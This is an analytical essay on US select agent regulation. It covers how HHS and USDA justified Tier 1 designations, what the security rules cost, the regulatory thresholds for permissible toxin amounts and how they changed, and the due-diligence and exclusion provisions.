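Several commenters in 2012 questioned the logic of the Tier 1 selection. The bacteria that cause plague, tularaemia, anthrax, glanders and melioidosis were included, even though these diseases can be treated with antibiotics. Lassa fever virus and most of the other haemorrhagic fever viruses were not, although commenters considered them as dangerous as Ebola and Marburg, and some had no known treatment.

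The two-part assessment probably explains much of this. Treatment is only one of 20 considerations, and a disease that antibiotics can cure may still overwhelm hospitals if thousands of people catch it at once. A deadly virus could also be left out of Tier 1 because the security experts saw little sign that anyone wanted to use it. However, HHS did not explain this explicitly, and its replies on individual agents varied in quality.

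HHS had a fairly strong case for *F. tularensis*. Commenters said that tularaemia does not spread between people and lacks the potential for high mortality. HHS pointed to the low infectious dose, the bacterium's hardiness and a well-documented history of weapons development, which bears directly on the risk of misuse.

HHS only partly answered objections to making *B. pseudomallei*, which causes melioidosis, a Tier 1 agent. Commenters argued that 99.9 percent of infections cause no symptoms and that, unlike its relative *B. mallei*, the bacterium had no history as a successful weapon. HHS replied that the two are equally virulent in animals and that American doctors might be slow to recognise such a rare disease, but it did not address the point about weapons. FESAP could have relied instead on evidence of hostile interest in the bacterium, though HHS mentioned none.

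HHS said it considered each haemorrhagic fever virus separately because the viruses differ in severity and transmissibility. That is reasonable, but HHS never said which differences led it to put Ebola and Marburg in Tier 1 and leave Lassa out.

The reconstructed 1918 influenza virus was harder to classify. One commenter wanted it in Tier 1 because the original pandemic killed at least 50 million people. HHS replied that up to 60 percent of Americans may have some immunity, and that vaccines and antiviral drugs might be available. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths than in 1918. But HHS also acknowledged that the virus probably exists only in laboratories, so an outbreak would most likely come from a failure of laboratory safety or security. HHS treated this as a reason to keep the virus on the list, though it is at least as good a reason to require Tier 1 security.

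USDA had a similar difficulty with *Xanthomonas oryzae*, a bacterium that attacks rice. When a commenter asked APHIS to remove it from the list, the agency cited past weapons work and defended the listing in almost the same words as the Tier 1 test. But APHIS put no plant pathogens in Tier 1. Either the bacterium belonged in Tier 1, or APHIS was using the test for the highest tier to justify an ordinary listing.

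Commenters also asked why there was a Tier 1 but no Tier 2. HHS said it had considered and rejected a Tier 2 because it did not want to suggest that the remaining agents were less dangerous than before, and because it thought more levels would complicate compliance. The first reason is mostly about labels, since laboratories can see that the other agents have lighter rules. The second is more persuasive, as the *Clostridium* decision of 2024 shows.

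### Nipah in, *Clostridium* not out

In January 2024 HHS proposed adding Nipah virus to Tier 1 and downgrading the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin to ordinary select agents, while leaving the toxin itself in Tier 1. In the final rule that December, HHS added Nipah virus but kept the bacteria in Tier 1.

Nine of the ten commenters on Nipah opposed its Tier 1 designation. Eight said HHS had not shown why Nipah deserved it more than other listed agents in Risk Group 4, the highest class of laboratory hazard, and the ninth questioned what the designation would achieve. HHS replied in the Federal Register that Nipah spreads between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of those it infects, and can leave survivors with lasting neurological damage.

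All of that concerns the severity of the disease. HHS asserted elsewhere in the rule that Nipah carries a great risk of deliberate misuse, but it cited no threat assessment or history of weapons work. It also did not compare Nipah with the other Risk Group 4 agents, although most of the objectors had asked for that comparison. The designation may be right, but the published argument supports only the severity half of the test.

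Few laboratories are likely to notice much difference from Nipah's Tier 1 designation, because every institution registered for Nipah was already registered for another Tier 1 agent and had the extra measures in place. HHS used this to show that the change would cost little, but it also means the immediate gain in security is probably small. The gain would be greater if a laboratory with no other Tier 1 agent wanted to start work on Nipah.

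USDA also made Nipah virus a Tier 1 agent. It had left the change out of its own proposal, which APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) calls an "inadvertent oversight". Because Nipah is an overlap agent, APHIS added the Tier 1 designation anyway to keep its rules consistent with HHS's.

HHS had more support for its proposal to downgrade *Clostridium*. Nine of 14 commenters favoured it, three objected and two wanted clarification. The bacteria do not usually cause disease themselves, and HHS concluded that they "do not meet the standard of Tier 1", but it kept them in Tier 1.

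The objectors had persuaded HHS that putting the bacteria and the toxin in different tiers would be hard to manage. A culture of the bacteria can produce the toxin, so one experiment might begin under ordinary rules and end under Tier 1 rules. Staff would need to know at which step the requirements changed, and inspectors would have to check that staff had followed the right ones. Very small amounts of the toxin are not regulated, which would have complicated matters further. Two commenters said HHS should treat the bacteria, the toxin and the regulated genetic material alike, whichever tier it chose.

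This practical argument is sensible, but it fits poorly with the Nipah decision. HHS said that leaving Nipah out of Tier 1 would put the department out of compliance with the executive order. Yet a few pages earlier, it had kept the toxin-producing bacteria in Tier 1 while accepting that they fell short of the order's standard. HHS could have argued that the bacteria share the toxin's risk because they make it. It came close to saying this but based its decision on logistics.

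### What the extra rules cost

HHS and USDA estimated in 2012 that suitability assessments and occupational health programmes would cost Tier 1 holders $2.8 million to $4.4 million in total, or about $9,600 to $15,100 for each of 292 institutions. They called these maximum figures because many institutions already had similar programmes and not everyone counted would work with a Tier 1 agent. The estimate left out barriers, alarms and guards. HHS expected existing holders to need little new spending on these, but that expectation does not apply to institutions acquiring a Tier 1 agent for the first time.

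The departments compared these costs with the damage from the 2001 attacks, which included $2 billion in lost postal revenue and $3 billion for decontaminating postal facilities and buying equipment to sanitise mail. On those numbers, even if laboratories paid the full $4.4 million every year, the rules would be worth their cost if they prevented one such attack every 1,100 years or so. The comparison leaves out any research that the rules discourage, and the departments did not estimate how much the rules reduce the chance of an attack.

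The number of entities registered for Tier 1 agents has fallen from 292 of 365 in 2012 to about 120 in 2024, when the Federal Select Agent Program reported that 52 percent of its 230 registered entities held that registration. Removals from the select agent list cannot be the direct cause, because no Tier 1 agent has been removed. Some institutions may have given up their stocks to avoid the new duties, but they could also have lost funding, merged collections or changed their research. The figures do not show which of these explanations is correct, and the decline could mean better security, less useful research or both.

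Wells and colleagues argue that the burden deters research by leading laboratories to choose organisms that are easier to study, which leaves fewer experts and less knowledge to draw on in an outbreak. They also point out that the government has no mechanism for measuring whether the rules reduce risk. Their argument about deterrence is plausible, but they base it on earlier literature and do not measure how much research Tier 1 status itself has prevented.

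Their criticism of how agents leave Tier 1 is easier to verify. The government has published criteria for adding an agent to Tier 1 but none for removing one, and both changes since 2012 have been additions. Wells and colleagues suggest that plague may owe its place partly to old weapons programmes, though sanitation and medicine now work well against it. They propose setting thresholds for factors such as treatment, so that researchers would know what evidence could justify a lower tier. The endangered species list takes a similar approach, using the same criteria to add and remove species. Thresholds would make the scientific part of the assessment clearer, but new drugs don't change an agent's history of weaponisation, and the government would still have to decide how long that history should count.

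Tier 1 security also does little to prevent some laboratory accidents. In June 2014, 14 months after the new security rules took effect, CDC staff moved anthrax samples to a lower-containment laboratory without having inactivated them properly. Haines and Gronvall report that 75 staff members were exposed, though none fell ill. Suitability assessments are meant to find people who might cause harm deliberately, but these were authorised staff following a procedure that nobody had validated for anthrax. The White House reconvened FESAP to review safety as well as security, alongside a second committee. Haines and Gronvall found that by 2022 the government had only partly carried out 11 of the two groups' 33 recommendations and had not acted on another six. No one had set up the proposed system for reporting accidents and near misses without fear of punishment.

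## When is an amount of toxin too small to be regulated?

Botulinum neurotoxin is in Tier 1, but a researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of it without registering. Each of the other eight listed toxins also has a permissible amount, the highest being 10 grams, but no listed microbe does.

Toxins do not reproduce, so the government can estimate the most harm that a given quantity, such as a milligram of ricin, could do. A weight limit would be nearly meaningless for plague bacteria, because a trace can grow into a large culture. Regulated genetic material that encodes a toxin has no permissible amount either, since a laboratory could use it to make more of the toxin.

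### Whose toxin counts

The limit in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to the total amount of a toxin controlled by one principal investigator, treating physician or veterinarian, or commercial manufacturer or distributor. The total must not exceed the limit at any time, so exactly 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin is still a permissible amount.

The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* defines a principal investigator as the one person an institution designates to direct a project. Toxin that the investigator hands to a research assistant still counts towards the investigator's total. If the investigator keeps a regulated amount in one laboratory and the assistant works with a little of it in another, the institution must register both rooms.

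The limit applies to each investigator, not to the institution. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, a university with several ricin researchers need not register if each stays within the limit. In 2012 a commenter asked HHS to say this in the regulation. HHS declined, replying that the existing wording already guarded against toxin building up unnoticed through purchases by several investigators. The reply is puzzling because that wording counts each investigator separately, as the guidance now makes clear.

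Since 2017 the regulations have stated that an institution registered for a toxin must meet all the requirements for it, even if it holds less than the limit.

### How the limits have changed

CDC's *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation* (2008) gives the older limits, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Permissible Toxin Amounts* gives the current ones.

| Toxin | Before 2017 | After the 2017 rule | Since January 2025 |
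|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 0.5 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg |
| Conotoxins (short, paralytic alpha type) | 100 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg |
| Diacetoxyscirpenol | 1,000 mg | 10,000 mg | 10,000 mg |
| Ricin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Saxitoxin | 100 mg | 500 mg | 500 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins (subtypes A to E) | 5 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| T-2 toxin | 1,000 mg | 10,000 mg | 10,000 mg |
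| Tetrodotoxin | 100 mg | 500 mg | 500 mg |

The January 2017 final rule in the Federal Register raised eight of the nine toxin limits, effective 21 February that year. The increases ranged from twofold for botulinum neurotoxins to twentyfold for staphylococcal enterotoxins. The rule did not change which toxins were on the list.

HHS's 2016 proposal in the Federal Register would have removed conotoxins from the list on the grounds that they were less toxic than other listed toxins, so it did not propose a higher limit for them. When HHS dropped its proposed removals a year later, the old limit of 100 mg stayed in place.

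After its next review, HHS raised the limit for conotoxins to 200 mg, effective 16 January 2025. In the December 2024 final rule, it explained that their lethal doses were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits. All eight commenters on the change supported it. HHS did not explain in the rule why it chose 200 mg, which is still well below the limits for most of the other toxins.

### How HHS chooses the figures

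In 2012 HHS said it based the limits on each toxin's potency and on how much a person could hold without threatening public safety or raising concerns about use as a weapon. For the 2017 increases, it also used Department of Homeland Security models of how different quantities of each toxin could affect public health. HHS chose limits at which the models predicted that few people would receive a dangerous dose. It also used the department's models for the conotoxin increase.

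Ten commenters supported the 2017 increases in the toxin limits, three opposed them in general, and two objected to the new ricin limit. One commenter argued that news coverage and public reaction help determine how serious an incident is, and that HHS should also consider how much toxin researchers need. HHS rejected both points, saying that media attention was not a proper basis for regulating a toxin and that research need was subjective because a small academic laboratory uses much less toxin than a developer of detection tests.

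Critics of the higher ricin limit feared that it would cause more accidents among laboratory staff and put more toxin within reach of people who might misuse it. HHS answered that the most dangerous kinds of exposure were unlikely to happen by accident. It accepted that someone with bad intentions could obtain more ricin under the new limit, but did not believe that this amount posed a severe threat to public health and safety, which is the right legal test. HHS was less consistent about research needs, because it also defended the increase by saying that laboratories could manage their stocks more efficiently.

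### A worked example

Suppose an investigator at an unregistered university holds 0.6 mg of botulinum neurotoxin and accepts another 0.5 mg from a colleague. Each amount is below the 1 mg limit, but the investigator now controls 1.1 mg, so the exclusion no longer applies and FSAP regulates all of it. Botulinum neurotoxin is also the only Tier 1 toxin, so the university needs the additional security and staff assessments as well as registration.

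Under the program's guidance, the investigator and the university are in violation. Using 0.2 mg the next day would not undo this, because the limit applies at all times. The investigator could have stayed within the rules by accepting no more than 0.4 mg. To hold the full 1.1 mg, the university would have had to register and put the Tier 1 measures in place before the toxin arrived. Before the 2017 rule, even the original 0.6 mg would have been over the limit.

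### The toxins HHS dropped in 2012

Raising a limit helps only people with small stocks, but if HHS removes a toxin from the list, laboratories can hold any amount of it without registering. CDC's 2008 table had 12 toxin entries. In 2012, HHS removed three of them and narrowed two others. USDA shared responsibility for five of the 12 in 2008 but now regulates no toxins.

The conotoxin entry was the clearest case for narrowing. Commenters said the name could apply to several hundred thousand compounds in cone snail venom, most of them harmless to people. One of the compounds, ziconotide, is an approved drug for chronic pain, and others had reached clinical trials. Commenters complained that regulating the whole family unnecessarily burdened drug development.

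HHS had not proposed changing the conotoxin entry, but it agreed in part. The 2012 final rule in the Federal Register kept only the short, paralytic alpha conotoxins, which HHS considered toxic enough to threaten public health. In 2016, HHS proposed removing these too, citing low toxicity as a reason.

HHS kept staphylococcal enterotoxins A to E, which cause food poisoning, on the list because they are stable in the environment and it had evidence from primates that these five caused illness. One commenter worried that the rules would make the toxins harder for legitimate scientists to use than for terrorists. HHS did not answer this directly, but said it was regulating far fewer of the toxins than before.

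Shiga toxins, made by some strains of *E. coli*, had two entries, one for Shigatoxin itself and one for a group of related proteins. HHS removed both after a commenter argued that they were impractical as weapons. It agreed that the toxins are unstable and not very toxic when swallowed, which is how people are normally exposed. The worst effects of the illness also involve other features of the bacteria, which HHS did not regulate.

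One commenter said that listing Shiga toxins also affected transport, because federal transport policies extended the list to *E. coli* strains that produce listed toxins. This made it harder to ship those strains to public health laboratories. HHS expected that removing Shiga toxins from the list would help with these shipments.

The remaining toxin deleted from the list was *Clostridium perfringens* epsilon toxin. Veterinary laboratories often detect it in routine post-mortems, but in amounts far below the 100 mg limit that then applied. HHS acknowledged that existing exclusions and exemptions already addressed many of the laboratories' concerns, so it justified the removal mainly by the lack of evidence that the toxin harms people.

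### Duties below the limit

Anyone who transfers a permissible amount of toxin must still exercise "due diligence", whether or not they are registered. They must establish that the exclusion covers the recipient and that the recipient has a legitimate need, such as medical protection or genuine research. They must also report suspicious activity or a suspected violation of federal law.

The sender must record the recipient's name, institution and contact details, the toxin and amount, and the recipient's stated need for it. HHS added these recordkeeping requirements in 2017. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on due diligence confirms there is no federal form to fill in. The sender can ask the recipient for a written statement of need or document what they already know. HHS can inspect the records without notice. Exporting any amount of a listed toxin also requires a licence from the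 Department of Commerce.

When HHS proposed the due diligence duty, most academic commenters objected. They said it would not improve safety or security, and that a laboratory should not have to report a transfer when the recipient is at an institution with a clear research purpose. They also wanted definitions of "due diligence" and "legitimate need".

HHS kept the duty because someone might otherwise use a series of small shipments to stockpile a regulated amount unnoticed. It said that commercial suppliers already tracked their shipments and that registered entities kept records of internal transfers. It added that senders would have to record ordinary transfers but report only suspicious ones, which answered much of the complaint about burden. HHS's main argument is also persuasive, since a person's university post is little evidence of how much toxin they already have. In the example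 above, a colleague could have prevented the violation by asking about existing stocks.

HHS did not define the two terms, saying they were widely understood. The due diligence section of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* now describes the standard as the care a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances. In its examples, three small packages sent to the same recipient on one day count as a single amount. If the total is over the limit, the recipient must be registered and the sender must use the official transfer form. A second order a week after the first is a matter of judgement, and the sender may fill it if the need seems genuine and there is no reason to suspect stockpiling.

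### When the amount does not matter

Several other provisions cover toxins without setting a weight limit. Four are exclusions, and the one for approved medical products is an exemption.

| Provision | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nontoxic forms | Toxins that can no longer cause harm | They remain nontoxic |
| Animals | An animal given or exposed to a toxin | None |
| Samples | Toxin identified in a food or clinical sample | It is the original sample |
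| By-products | Botulinum neurotoxin made while studying the bacteria | No one collects or purifies it, and the laboratory destroys it within 30 days of starting the culture |
| Approved medical products | The finished product | Its use is for the approved purpose and follows the relevant law |

Nontoxic forms of a toxin include toxoids, which have been inactivated by heat or chemicals but are still useful in vaccine research. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions*, nontoxic forms are excluded automatically, whereas a toxin that is only weaker than the original needs a decision from HHS. A chemical variant with similar toxicity remains regulated.

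Until 2017 the regulations referred to "nonfunctional" toxins, which caused confusion. Botulinum neurotoxin has three working parts, and disabling one can make the whole molecule harmless even if the other two still function. HHS changed the word to "nontoxic" to make clear that regulation depends on whether the toxin can cause disease.

Animals given a toxin have been excluded from the regulations since 2012, so laboratories need not keep them in registered space. HHS reasoned that anyone trying to recover the toxin from an animal would get little of it, and that it might no longer be active. There is no equivalent exclusion for animals that researchers infect with a listed microbe.

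HHS added the exclusions for samples and by-products in 2017. Laboratories that test food or patients' samples usually do not know how much toxin is present, so a weight limit would be hard to apply. HHS had proposed that the by-product exclusion cover every listed toxin, but limited it to botulinum neurotoxin. FSAP already oversees work with the bacteria that make botulinum neurotoxin, because they are themselves select agents, but it does not oversee work with *Staphylococcus aureus*, which makes staphylococcal enterotoxins.

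The exemption for approved products lets doctors use licensed botulinum toxin medicines without registering. In 2012 a commenter questioned why laboratories with tiny amounts of the toxin should be regulated when drug factories with much more would be exempt. HHS replied that the factories must follow the select agent rules while they hold the toxin, and that only the finished medicine is exempt.
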